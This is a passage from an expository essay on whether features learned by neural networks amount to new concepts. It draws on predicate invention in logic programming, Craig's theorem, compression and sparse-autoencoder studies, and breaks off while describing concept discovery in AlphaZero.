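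Flener, in *Predicate Invention in Inductive Program Synthesis*, calls an invention necessary if and only if no finite program for the target concept exists in the old vocabulary. He contrasts two examples. In one, a learner has to work out what a granddaughter is from facts about who is female and who is a parent of whom. It might produce these rules, where the arrow means "if" and a comma means "and":

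grandDaughter(*G*, *P*) ← parent(*P*, *Q*), daughter(*G*, *Q*)

daughter(*D*, *P*) ← parent(*P*, *D*), female(*D*)

The learner has invented "daughter", but it could have managed without it. Substituting the definition of "daughter" into the rule for granddaughters gives

grandDaughter(*G*, *P*) ← parent(*P*, *Q*), parent(*Q*, *G*), female(*G*)

and the new word has disappeared. "Daughter" is an explicit definition in the sense above.

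In the other example, the learner has to sort lists of numbers and has no background predicates. Its rule sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number in the right place. "Insert" is an invented predicate that needs its own rules. If the number is no larger than the first item of the sorted list, it goes at the front. Otherwise, the first item stays where it is and the number is inserted into the rest of the list. Substituting the definition of "insert" cannot eliminate the predicate, because the definition itself uses "insert". Flener points out that necessary predicates are always recursive, since otherwise one could substitute them away.

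A recursive predicate is not always necessary, however. If the background already contains "is a permutation of" and "is in order", a learner can define sorting without "insert", because a sorted version of a list is a permutation of it that is in order. The resulting program is very slow. It may have to check all 3,628,800 permutations of a list of ten different numbers, whereas sorting the list by insertion takes at most 45 comparisons. "Insert" would then be worth having even though it was not necessary. Flener calls it "useful" in this case, but he reserves that word for recursive predicates and calls "daughter" merely "interesting". In the ordinary sense both are useful, since each makes something easier to state or to compute.

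The sorting example also shows that a learner can need some new predicate without needing any particular one. Flener notes that a learner will need a different auxiliary predicate if it breaks up the problem differently. One that splits the list in half and sorts each half has to merge the results, so it needs "merge" rather than "insert". Similarly, if two networks, or two runs of an autoencoder, produce different new features, that does not show that the old vocabulary was good enough.

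A necessary predicate can also be easy to understand. "Insert" is necessary for a learner that starts with nothing, but a few sentences were enough to explain it here. Necessity in this sense depends on which finite programs exist in a restricted language, so a necessary feature need not belong to the theory-requiring categories.

### Why finite data never force a new term

The definition of necessity applies to the whole target concept, which in the sorting example covers infinitely many lists. Stahl points out in *Predicate Invention in ILP* that a finite set of examples never requires a new predicate, because the learner can always use the positive examples themselves as its theory. Flener's sorting problem starts from four examples. A program could reproduce those four by storing them, but it could not sort a fifth list.

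*Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming* (Athakravi, Broda and Russo, 2012) gives a small example that is an apparent exception. Alex and Bob are both birds, but only Alex flies. The learner may use only general rules about birds, and no such rule can separate the two. It therefore has to invent a predicate *p*, record that *p* is true of Alex, and conclude that whatever has *p* flies. The learner needs *p* only because its instructions prevent it from writing "Alex flies" directly.

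Alex and Bob are also the kind of pair used in Padoa's method, since they agree on every old predicate but differ in whether they fly. The invented predicate records which of them flies but not why, so it does not help predict whether the next bird flies. In another version of the problem, the background also includes the fact that Alex is a pigeon, so the learner can use the rule that pigeons fly and does not need *p*. The first version seemed to need a new concept only because its background lacked this fact.

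To ask whether a new term is necessary, one therefore has to imagine an endless supply of examples. Stephen Kleene published a theorem in 1952 about facts that a computer program could list one after another, even if it would never finish. It shows that some finite set of axioms implies all of these facts, provided that the axioms may contain additional predicates. Stahl explains that the right new predicates will therefore always allow a learner to succeed in this setting. But Kleene's proof adds predicates whether or not they are necessary, and it does not provide a practical way to find good ones.

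Stahl also shows that no algorithm can take an arbitrary list of this kind and always determine correctly whether a finite theory in the old vocabulary would have been enough. Whether a new term is necessary is therefore undecidable in general, though it can still be proved in some individual cases.

A learner that may choose only from a finite list of possible theories is an exception, because it can check them one by one. A length limit has the same effect, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many short formulas. A computer can therefore determine, for any finite dataset, whether a feature is a short composition of given concepts, although the search may take a long time. If it isn't, the feature may still have a longer definition.

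Since the general question is undecidable, learning programs rely on rules of thumb, several of which Stahl describes. MENDEL treats its vocabulary as inadequate when its theory grows beyond a fixed size. MOBAL invents a predicate when no existing one separates the cases where a rule works from its exceptions. It keeps the new predicate only if it can find enough rules that involve it, which gives some protection against a label that merely lists the exceptions. DBC stops inventing when a new predicate would have exactly the same examples as the one it was supposed to help define, because defining the new predicate would then be the same problem as defining the original.

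Inventing predicates doesn't always help, either. Stahl (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP*, proves that in some restricted languages, a learner that fails with the old vocabulary will still fail after adding new predicates. In those cases, the learner fails because the language restricts what it can do with its terms.

### Craig's theorem and the theoretician's dilemma

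Philosophers of science have asked a similar question, whether science could do without terms it already uses, such as "electron" and "gravitational field". Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, starts with an easy case. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, defined as its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's. We can state the same law without the term by saying that the solid floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's. The predictions are the same, so "specific gravity" is as dispensable as "daughter".

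The dilemma extends this to all theoretical terms. If such terms serve their purpose, they connect some observations to others. But then a law could connect those observations directly, so the terms are unnecessary. If they don't serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary. Some psychologists of the time found this argument attractive. B. F. Skinner argued that if a stimulus produces an inner state and the inner state produces a response, one might as well study how the response depends on the stimulus.

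Unlike specific gravity, many theoretical terms have no explicit definition, so it is not obvious that scientists could eliminate them as well. A theorem by the logician William Craig shows that in one sense they could. For any theory whose axioms and rules of proof a computer could check, and any division of its terms into old and new, there is another theory that uses only the old terms and has exactly the same consequences stated in those terms.

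In the standard construction, a program lists all the consequences of the original theory that contain only old terms, as *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on. These could serve as the axioms of the new theory, except that there may be no way to check whether a given sentence is on the list, since one that hasn't appeared yet might appear later. Craig solved this by repeating each sentence as many times as its position in the list, so that the third axiom is *A*₃ ∧ *A*₃ ∧ *A*₃. The repetition records the sentence's position without changing its meaning. To check a candidate, one counts the repetitions, runs the program until it has produced that many sentences, and checks whether the last one is the repeated sentence.

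The resulting theory has infinitely many axioms, which include every old-vocabulary consequence in some form. Hempel notes that Craig's method produces an infinite list even when a finite one would be enough. For some theories no finite list exists, and no general method can identify these theories. Stahl describes much the same obstacle for learning programs.

Kleene's theorem lets one replace an infinite list of facts with a finite theory by adding terms. Craig's theorem lets one remove those terms again if one accepts an infinite list of axioms. A new term can therefore be necessary in Flener's sense and eliminable in Craig's, because only Flener's requires a finite theory.

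Craig's theorem applies wherever one draws the line between old and new terms, as long as a computer could tell which side a term is on. The old terms could be the baseline vocabulary for judging a feature just as well as terms that describe observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), David Lewis proposed drawing the line historically, so that a term is theoretical relative to the theory that introduced it and the old terms are those that people already understood.

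Hempel does not think that scientists should follow Craig's recipe. The infinite theory it produces would be unmanageable in practice, and it would lose the suggestions for further research that theoretical ideas provide. He also argues that some useful predictions would disappear, using a deliberately simple theory of white phosphorus as an example. In this theory, white phosphorus smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the surrounding air is warmer than 30 °C. The theoretical terms are "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C".

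The theory has no consequences in the old vocabulary apart from logical truths. It describes what white phosphorus is like, but it gives no set of observable properties from which one could deduce that an object is white phosphorus. The theory is consistent with any observations, because it could be true even if there were no white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature. Craig's version of it would therefore be empty. Yet a chemist who found an object with all five properties would reasonably conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire in warm air. The theoretical terms support this prediction, although it can't be deduced.

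One could restore the prediction by adding a statistical law, stated in the old vocabulary, that objects with those five properties usually catch fire in warm air. But this law does not follow deductively from the original theory, so Craig's procedure would not produce it, and someone without the idea of a single substance behind the five properties would have had less reason to look for it. The theorem shows that one can eliminate a term from an existing theory, but not that anyone could have found the same laws without the term.

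### What compression can show

Most everyday terms are convenient in a simpler way, because they save people from repeating themselves. The saving in description length is the length of the text without the new term, minus the combined length of the term's definition and the same text rewritten to use it.

Suppose that a phrase of 12 symbols occurs 40 times in a text. Written out in full each time, it takes up 40 × 12 = 480 symbols. If a one-symbol name replaces it, the 40 uses take up 40 symbols and the definition another 13, one for the name and 12 for the phrase, which makes 53 in total. (The exact figure depends on the notation, for instance on whether the definition needs an extra symbol to separate the name from the phrase.) In general, a name of length *k* for a phrase of length *m* that occurs *n* times saves space if

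*nk* + *k* + *m* < *nm*

A phrase that occurs only once isn't worth naming, since the name and its definition would take up 14 symbols in place of 12.

Athakravi and colleagues give an example in which inventing a term shortens a program only if enough rules use it. The program has one rule for pigeons, which have beaks, feathers and wings and can fly, and another for penguins, which have the same three features but cannot fly. Inventing "bird" for the shared features shortens both rules but adds a third to define it. If each mention of a predicate counts as one symbol, the program has 10 symbols either way. Adding another species with the three features and one further condition would bring the total to 15 without "bird" and 13 with it.

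Compression can also help a learner reject pointless new terms. When Athakravi and colleagues had their program reorganise the rules for "grandfather" and "grandmother", it found the shared idea of a grandparent. It also produced many other solutions that fitted the examples equally well, including one that only gave "parent" a second name. The researchers suggest choosing the solutions that shrink the set of rules the most.

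Such savings are evidence that a term is useful, but they don't show that it is necessary. The name in the 53-symbol text has an explicit definition, which anyone can use to restore the full 480 symbols. Even if the phrase occurred a million times, the name would be extremely convenient but still eliminable.

Compression would be relevant to whether a new term is necessary only if we could track it over unlimited data. If no finite theory in the old vocabulary covers every case, then the length of the shortest theory that covers the first *N* cases grows without limit as *N* increases. If that length stayed below some limit, there would be only finitely many candidate theories, so at least one of them would work for arbitrarily large *N* and therefore cover every case.

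In one of Flener's examples, the rule for granddaughters is slightly different without "daughter", but its length doesn't depend on how many families the data include. In the other, a learner without an auxiliary predicate such as "insert", and with no other background knowledge, has to keep adding sorted lists to its theory one by one. If the best account in old terms grows with every new batch of data, researchers have some reason to suspect that a new term is necessary, and MENDEL's rule of thumb relies on this. But growth so far doesn't prove that growth will continue, since there may be a finite theory that nobody has found.

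The same caution applies to units from a sparse autoencoder, since its training rewards something close to compression. A unit learned this way is useful for describing the activations, but we may not need a new term for it. An autoencoder trained on enough photographs of red birds on snow might well learn a unit for them, even though existing words already describe them.

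## Testing whether a feature is built from known concepts

In logic, testing whether a term can be defined from old ones assumes a complete list of the old terms. Researchers studying a trained network have only the concepts that someone has measured, and those measurements contain errors. Practical tests therefore estimate how much of a feature the known concepts account for, and the main difficulty is interpreting what they leave unexplained.

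### Predicting a feature from known concepts

The most direct test is a regression. Researchers measure known concepts *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ on many inputs and look for the weighted sum that comes closest to the feature's activity *f*:

*f*(*x*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c*₁(*x*) + … + *b*ₖ*c*ₖ(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

The remainder *r* is the part of the feature that the sum does not capture. *R*² is the share of the feature's variance that the sum explains. Hu and colleagues use *R*² to measure fidelity, and here it is applied to a single feature. Researchers should calculate it on inputs that were not used to choose the weights, since a sum with enough terms can fit chance variation.

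In an invented example, a network trained on microscope slides of tumours has a unit with no name. Pathologists measure each slide's cell density, nucleus size, number of dividing cells and stain darkness. Together, these measurements explain 85% of the variance in the unit's activity on new slides, leaving 15% unexplained.

The remainder is probably noise if it is unrelated to what happens to the patients and to the network's output, and does not reappear in the matching unit of a retrained autoencoder. The unit is then a composition of the four measurements, provided that the formula is short enough to meet the length limit on definitions.

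Suppose that the remainder has a correlation of 0.4 with whether the tumour returns, while the part explained by the four measurements has none. The correlation between the whole unit and recurrence is then only 0.4 × √0.15, or about 0.15. The whole unit would look like a mixture of familiar measurements that barely predicts recurrence. The remainder is the candidate for a new concept, but no one could tell that from the 85% figure.

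Researchers should rule out more ordinary explanations before counting the unit as a new concept. The unit might depend on the product of cell density and nucleus size, which a weighted sum can't express. If adding the product raises the explained share to 99% and the rest no longer predicts recurrence, the unit is built from known concepts after all. The list of concepts may also lack something ordinary. If one hospital treats more advanced cases and its scanner gives slides a slight tint, a unit that responds to the tint will predict recurrence, but the prediction will fail on slides from elsewhere.

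Measurement error is harder to notice. Suppose that the unit tracks only cell density, and does so exactly, but that error makes up 15% of the variance in the pathologists' counts. The counts will then explain 85% of the unit's variance. The remainder will still have a correlation of about 0.39 with true density, so it will help to predict anything that density predicts. The unit is only measuring a familiar concept more accurately than the pathologists did, but the remainder could be mistaken for a new one. Counting every slide twice and averaging would raise the explained share to about 92%. Better counts would not shrink the remainder if it reflected a different concept. If the remainder came only from measurement error, the explained part would also predict recurrence, which it did not do in the example above.

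Regression can also hide a new concept. If a new property of tumours has a correlation of 0.92 with cell density, density will explain about 85% of its variance (0.92² ≈ 0.85), even though the two properties are different. Slides on which they vary separately would show the difference, so a high explained share is more informative when the inputs are more varied.

*PLM-eXplain* similarly divides the representations of protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. One part is built from known, hand-crafted features, and the other is a compressed residual for information those features do not describe. Classifiers using the divided representations were accurate on three tasks. If the residual helps with a task, the known features were incomplete for that task. But the residual is an unlabelled list of numbers, so researchers would still have to find out what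 was missing.

### Splitting a feature into other features

Regression requires people to supply the known concepts. Another approach is to look for a feature's components among the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took the decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 units and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304.

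The unit for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The unit for the Android operating system split into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To check whether these lists were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, descriptions of a unit's parts and asked it to pick the unit from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

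A list of parts is not enough to define a feature, however. The physician Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, but a unit for Einstein should not be active on his name. The parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% could contain something new, or the second autoencoder may have been too small to reconstruct the directions well. And since the parts are themselves machine features, a successful split shows that a feature is built from known concepts only if people already have concepts for the parts.

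Training rewards autoencoders for having few active units, which encourages them to learn composite units. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one unit for each colour and each shape has six units, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine units, one for each pairing, so that a blue square activates only one. Training favours the larger dictionary, although "blue square" adds nothing to "blue" and "square". An unfamiliar unit in a very large dictionary may be a combination of this kind.

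Larger dictionaries also pick up information that smaller ones miss. To find which units add information, Leask and colleagues added units from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the unit carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the unit mostly duplicated information already there. In practice, they sorted units by whether any direction in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the unit's direction. This predicted the change in error fairly well for GPT-2.

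Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 units and found that 657 units in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. They call such units "novel", meaning new relative to the smaller dictionary. One of these units was active on the phrase "make sure", which English speakers already know.

They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of units that is complete, unique and impossible to divide further, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain features that are combinations of others. They are unsure whether a set of basic units exists, and they studied only two language models. Their result is compatible with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's finding that many features recur in dictionaries of every size, since a large dictionary can contain both recurring features and combinations of them. But it means that a claim that a feature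 cannot be split further holds only for a particular choice of dictionaries.

Researchers can also choose whether to split broad features or merge narrow ones. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) started with narrow features and merged them. They described each feature as a group of neurons that are active together, then applied the same procedure to the features. Features for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming. One can treat "programming" as the basic concept and "Python" as a special case, or build "programming" out of the individual languages. The network's structure is consistent with both, so researchers have to decide which concepts belong in the baseline.

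A concept may be a combination of existing features even if the autoencoder has never seen an example of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* counts a group of units as active only when every unit in it is active. The researchers scored groups with F1, which is high only if a group detects most examples of a concept and most of its detections are correct. On ten classes of photographs, the best single unit in one autoencoder scored 0.446 for tench, a freshwater fish, and a group of five scored 0.768. When the researchers trained autoencoders without tench photographs, combinations of units learned from the other classes could still partly detect tench.

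The lack of a unit for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is new to the network. The result is less surprising given that the researchers withheld tench only from the autoencoder. The activations came from a pretrained image model that may well have been trained on pictures of the fish.

Combinations can also pick out categories that no single unit covers. In Gemma 2 2B, one unit covered forms of "add" and another covered verbs related to sorting. Both were active on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete", which seem to form a sensible category. A simple rule was a good fit for 31% of the overlaps between units. Some overlaps had no apparent meaning, including one where the two units were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

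### Matching features to databases

Biologists have recorded much of their vocabulary in databases, so researchers can check thousands of features against it automatically. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for Geneformer, a model trained on records of gene activity in about 30 million cells. He trained a separate autoencoder on each of the model's 18 layers and obtained 82,525 units that were active at least sometimes.

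For each unit, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active on average and compared them with lists of genes in five databases. Each list gathers genes with something in common, such as a role in cell division. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 genes chosen at random would overlap with a list at least as much. For example, if 100 of 20,000 genes are on a list, 20 random genes will include 0.1 genes from the list on average, and the probability of including three or more is about 1 in 7,700. With 10,000 such lists, though, chance alone would produce about one overlap of this size, so he applied a correction meant to keep the expected share of false matches below 5%.

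By this standard, 43,241 of the 82,525 units (52.4%) matched at least one database term. The same procedure matched 31.0% of units in scGPT, another model of gene activity.

A match shows that a unit overlaps with a known category, but not that the two are the same. There were 336,067 matches in total, an average of nearly eight terms per unit that matched anything. A unit with three cell-division genes among its top 20 could match "cell division" while mainly tracking something the other 17 genes share. Researchers can't conclude that known categories fully account for a unit until they examine the part that doesn't overlap, as in the regression test.

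Kendiukhov also calls 99.8% of the units "novel", based only on their directions. He used singular value decomposition to find the 50 axes along which the layer's activations vary most, and counted a unit as "novel" if its direction had a cosine of 0.7 or less with every axis. Nearly all units were bound to qualify. If the units were all at right angles to one another, at most two could have a cosine above 0.7 with the same axis, so 50 axes could account for at most 100 of the roughly 4,600 units in a layer. The databases matched 52.5% of the "novel" units and 14.3% of the others. Singular value decomposition would therefore have missed most of these units, including many that represent familiar biology.

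Units that match nothing are harder to interpret. Kendiukhov looked for groups of them that shared many of their top genes, but only 2–3% formed such groups. Some of these groups were familiar, such as one for the proteins that make up ribosomes, where cells make proteins, so the test had missed some things that biologists already know. He also found that 95–98.5% of unmatched units belonged to the same clusters of activity as matched ones. But each layer had only 6–12 clusters, which covered nearly all of its units, so an unmatched unit was almost certain to share a cluster with a matched one. Kendiukhov accepts this limitation and concludes only that most unmatched units are probably not random noise.

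The choice of genes to compare also matters, because a unit may be most active on genes that merely accompany whatever it responds to. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) tried to find the genes that affect a feature's activity. They took a cell on which the feature was active and found the most similar cells on which it was not. In the first cell, they replaced the activity of one gene at a time with that gene's value in the similar cells. They used the genes whose replacement changed the feature most to interpret it. An immunologist then tried to name a sample of features from these genes, and the researchers separately matched features to a database. For nearly half of the features, both methods failed. Claye and colleagues suggest that gaps in current biological knowledge may explain some of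 these failures, but they note that the immunologist relied on reference works that their software did not yet include.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared units from the protein language model ESM-2 with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed. In the best layer, 2,548 units matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the comparison, no units matched these biological concepts, although hundreds still tracked individual amino acids. Database matching therefore distinguished this trained network from a random one, which scores for automatic descriptions had often failed to do.

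The rule for counting matches can determine whether a feature appears to match a known concept. One unit was active on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a protein region hundreds of amino acids long. Counted by amino acid, the unit detected only 1.1% of the concept. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as detected if the unit was active anywhere inside it, which raised the figure to 100%. Under the stricter count, a reliable detector would have looked like an unmatched feature.

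Across layers, fewer than 20% of units matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but Simon and Zou found the gaps they confirmed in the database through units that did match. One unit was active on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, recorded a Nudix pattern in the remaining protein. The unit represented a known concept, and the Swiss-Prot curators had not labelled that protein with it.

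One of the unmatched units responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot does not label. Simon and Zou suggest that other unmatched units could point to unrecognised patterns, but they leave that for future work. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) later extended the search to more than 20 sources of annotations. A unit that matches nothing in one database may match something in another, so the databases searched are part of the baseline.

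### New coordinates for old variables

Known concepts can also look new because a network has mixed them together. In an example from physics, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*) tried to use video alone to find a system's state variables, the quantities that together describe its condition completely. A single frame of their videos contains 49,152 numbers, but a swinging pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing.

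Chen and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next frames after compressing the current ones into a shorter list of numbers. They then estimated how many independent quantities the list contained by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grew with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in *d* dimensions. Because positions and velocities come in pairs, they rounded their estimates to the nearest even number. They got the correct values of four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. Finally, they trained another network to compress the list into that many variables.

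Getting the number right did not tell them what each variable meant, because many sets of variables describe the same motion equally well. Suppose that *a* and *b* are two familiar quantities that vary independently and by the same amount, and that a network learns

*u* = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and *v* = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*

Neither *u* nor *v* has a correlation above 0.8 with either familiar quantity, *a* or *b*, so a search for close matches could report *u* and *v* as two unknown variables. But *a* = 0.6*u* + 0.8*v* and *b* = 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*, so the two pairs contain the same information. Regression on *a* and *b* together would explain all of the variance in *u* and *v*.

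Linear regression can miss a mixture of known concepts that isn't a weighted sum. A pendulum's energy depends only on its angle and angular velocity. If the pendulum swings equally to both sides, its energy has no correlation with either one, because a swing to the left has the same energy as its mirror image to the right. A weighted sum of the two would therefore explain none of the variance in energy, while a formula using the square of the angular velocity and the cosine of the angle would explain all of it. Energy is a composition of these concepts, but it is still well worth naming.

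To detect a change of coordinates, researchers need to compare whole sets of variables in both directions. Chen and colleagues tested one direction by training a small network to recover familiar quantities from the learned variables. For the single pendulum, the network recovered the angle with an average error of about 6 degrees, compared with 20 degrees or more when it used the same number of variables from principal component analysis. The learned variables therefore seem to contain much of the familiar information in another form. Chen and colleagues had no known set of variables to compare with for their videos of flames and a lava lamp.

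The number of variables can show that a baseline is missing something. Describing the elastic double pendulum with only two angles and their rates of change gives four variables, but the motion in the video requires six. The other two are how far the elastic arm has stretched and how fast its length is changing, and no combination of the first four can supply them.

*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) uses a similar method but also makes the learned variables change smoothly over time. This rules out some awkward mixtures but can't identify a unique set of variables, because *u* and *v* in the example above change just as smoothly as *a* and *b*.

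### Hiding known concepts to measure a hit rate

Researchers can test a method for finding new concepts by hiding some known ones and counting how many it recovers. They can't directly measure how often it finds undiscovered concepts, because nobody has a list of those to check against.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on an image model's activations without labels. They then tested whether each kind of object in a separate set of photographs had a corresponding unit, using outlines and labels that people had added. A class counted as found if ranking parts of the images by a unit's activity gave an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means that every part showing the object ranks above every part that does not. Units were found for 26.4% of the classes with the autoencoder,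 compared with 7.9% with principal component analysis. A variant that trains several nested dictionaries at once reached 40.5%, but its reconstructions were much less accurate.

Even with a lenient threshold of 0.3, the standard autoencoder missed nearly three-quarters of the classes. Failing to find a unit for some property is therefore poor evidence that the image model doesn't represent it.

Beattie and colleagues ran two further tests on traits that matter to biologists. In one, units from an autoencoder corresponded to parts of fish such as the head and the dorsal fin. In the other, the researchers ranked units by how well they separated two subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose subspecies can look almost alike. A unit's score is 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the probability that the unit is more active on a random image of one subspecies than on a random image of the other.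 A unit with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.8, and one no better than chance scores 0. Units that corresponded to traits experts already use to tell the butterflies apart ranked near the top. This ranking uses the subspecies labels, but nobody has to specify the trait in advance.

Hiding a concept's label is an easier test than leaving out every example of it, as was done with tench. The autoencoder had no label for "person", but it could still learn from photographs of people. The hidden concepts are also ones that people found worth naming, and these may be more common and more visible than the ones people have overlooked. In experiments with artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered mostly the common directions. Methods therefore probably find known concepts more often than unknown ones.

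Researchers could test the novelty verdict itself in a similar way. In the tumour example, they could remove cell density from the list of known concepts and see whether the regression flags a unit that tracks it. They would also need to know how often the test flags combinations of known concepts, because when new concepts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false discoveries than real ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 features out of 1,000 are new and that a test flags 80% of the new ones and 5% of the rest. It will flag 8 new features and about 50 familiar ones, so only about one in seven flagged features will be new. Beattie and colleagues present their results as validation of a method and leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work.

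## A novelty test carried out in full on a chess program

Most searches for new concepts stop at a list of candidates. After extracting candidates from AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues also discarded those that seemed useless or familiar and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best chess players. Chess suits such a study because human play has a long written record and the best programs have been stronger than any person for years.

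Interpretability research has mostly studied the overlap between human knowledge (*H*) and machine knowledge (*M*), but Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge in *M* that is outside *H*. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

A machine may play better than people because it calculates more, because it uses knowledge people already have in new ways, or because it contains knowledge people lack. Schut and colleagues set aside the first explanation and group the other two as "superhuman knowledge". The region outside *H* therefore includes new combinations of familiar ideas as well as unfamiliar ideas.

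*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides that region further. People may be able to learn some machine concepts with effort or a good explanation, while others, which the paper calls "alien concepts", may be effectively untranslatable. A search that keeps only teachable concepts excludes the untranslatable ones, so its success would not show that they are rare.

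### Finding candidates in AlphaZero's plans

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses these to explore possible continuations and selects the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could explain why the program chose one continuation over another, so each of their concepts concerns a plan of several moves.

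They started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. This selection favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

Let *z*⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after *t* moves of the line AlphaZero chose, and *z*⁻ₜ its activations after *t* moves of a line it rejected. The concept is the vector *v* that solves this problem:

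minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t* ≤ *T*

The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one. Schut and colleagues reverse them when a plan is meant to prevent something. They try to leave out irrelevant information by minimising ‖*v*‖₁, which favours a vector with few non-zero entries, as in a sparse autoencoder. They also add inequalities from rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, and ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

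As printed, the problem is solved by *v* = 0, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude this solution, for example by requiring a difference of at least 1. In an invented example, activations have three entries, and the chosen line minus the rejected line is (1, 0.5, 0) after one move and (1, −1, 0.5) after two. The solution is then *v* = (1, 0, 0), because only the first entry is higher in the chosen line by at least 1 both times.

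Real layers are much larger. At layer 19, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, *v* has 16,384 entries, so a vector can easily satisfy the inequalities from one position by chance. They tested the method on known chess concepts and report that it worked well with little data, but they expected many of the new vectors to be familiar or to apply to only one position.

### Teaching an earlier version of the program

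Schut and colleagues' first filter, which they call teachability, is the transfer test from their definition of a concept. For each vector, they searched for other positions where the same inequalities hold. They called these positions prototypes and divided them at random into a training set and a test set.

The learner, or student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. It had to know how to play chess but not know the concept. They therefore took the latest saved version whose preferred move matched that of the finished program, the teacher, on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training adjusted the student's move probabilities *π*ₛ towards the teacher's, *π*ₜ, by minimising

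Σ KL(*π*ₜ(*x*), *π*ₛ(*x*))

over the training prototypes *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The measure of success was how often student and teacher preferred the same move on the test prototypes.

Any training on a stronger player's games might help a student, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. In the paper's examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero took another 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

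Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit was therefore general, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive. A stricter test of whether the student had learned a specific concept would have been to compare that concept's prototypes with those of another discovered concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the failure rate from trying to teach every candidate. The filter requires only that an earlier version of the same program can learn the concept, which doesn't guarantee that a person can.

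### Comparing concepts with human games

To look for concepts absent from human play, Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and 17,184 from its own. They arranged the activations for each set in a matrix with one row per position and one column per dimension. Each matrix's rank is the number of linearly independent directions that the activations span.

At layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, so at least 412 independent directions appeared in AlphaZero's games and not in the human ones. At layer 23, which helps to choose moves, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. The rank of the input was slightly higher for human games (730 against 728), so the difference does not seem to come from greater variety in AlphaZero's positions. There were more positions than dimensions, so the sample size did not cap the rank, but more human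 games could still have added directions.

A larger rank suggests that there may be something new in a layer without showing which concepts are new. The novelty score is meant to do that. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix *Z* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and provides a list of directions, usually ordered from the most strongly excited to the least. If *h*₁, *h*₂, … are the directions from human games and *a*₁, *a*₂, … those from AlphaZero's games, the score for a concept *v* using *k* directions from each is

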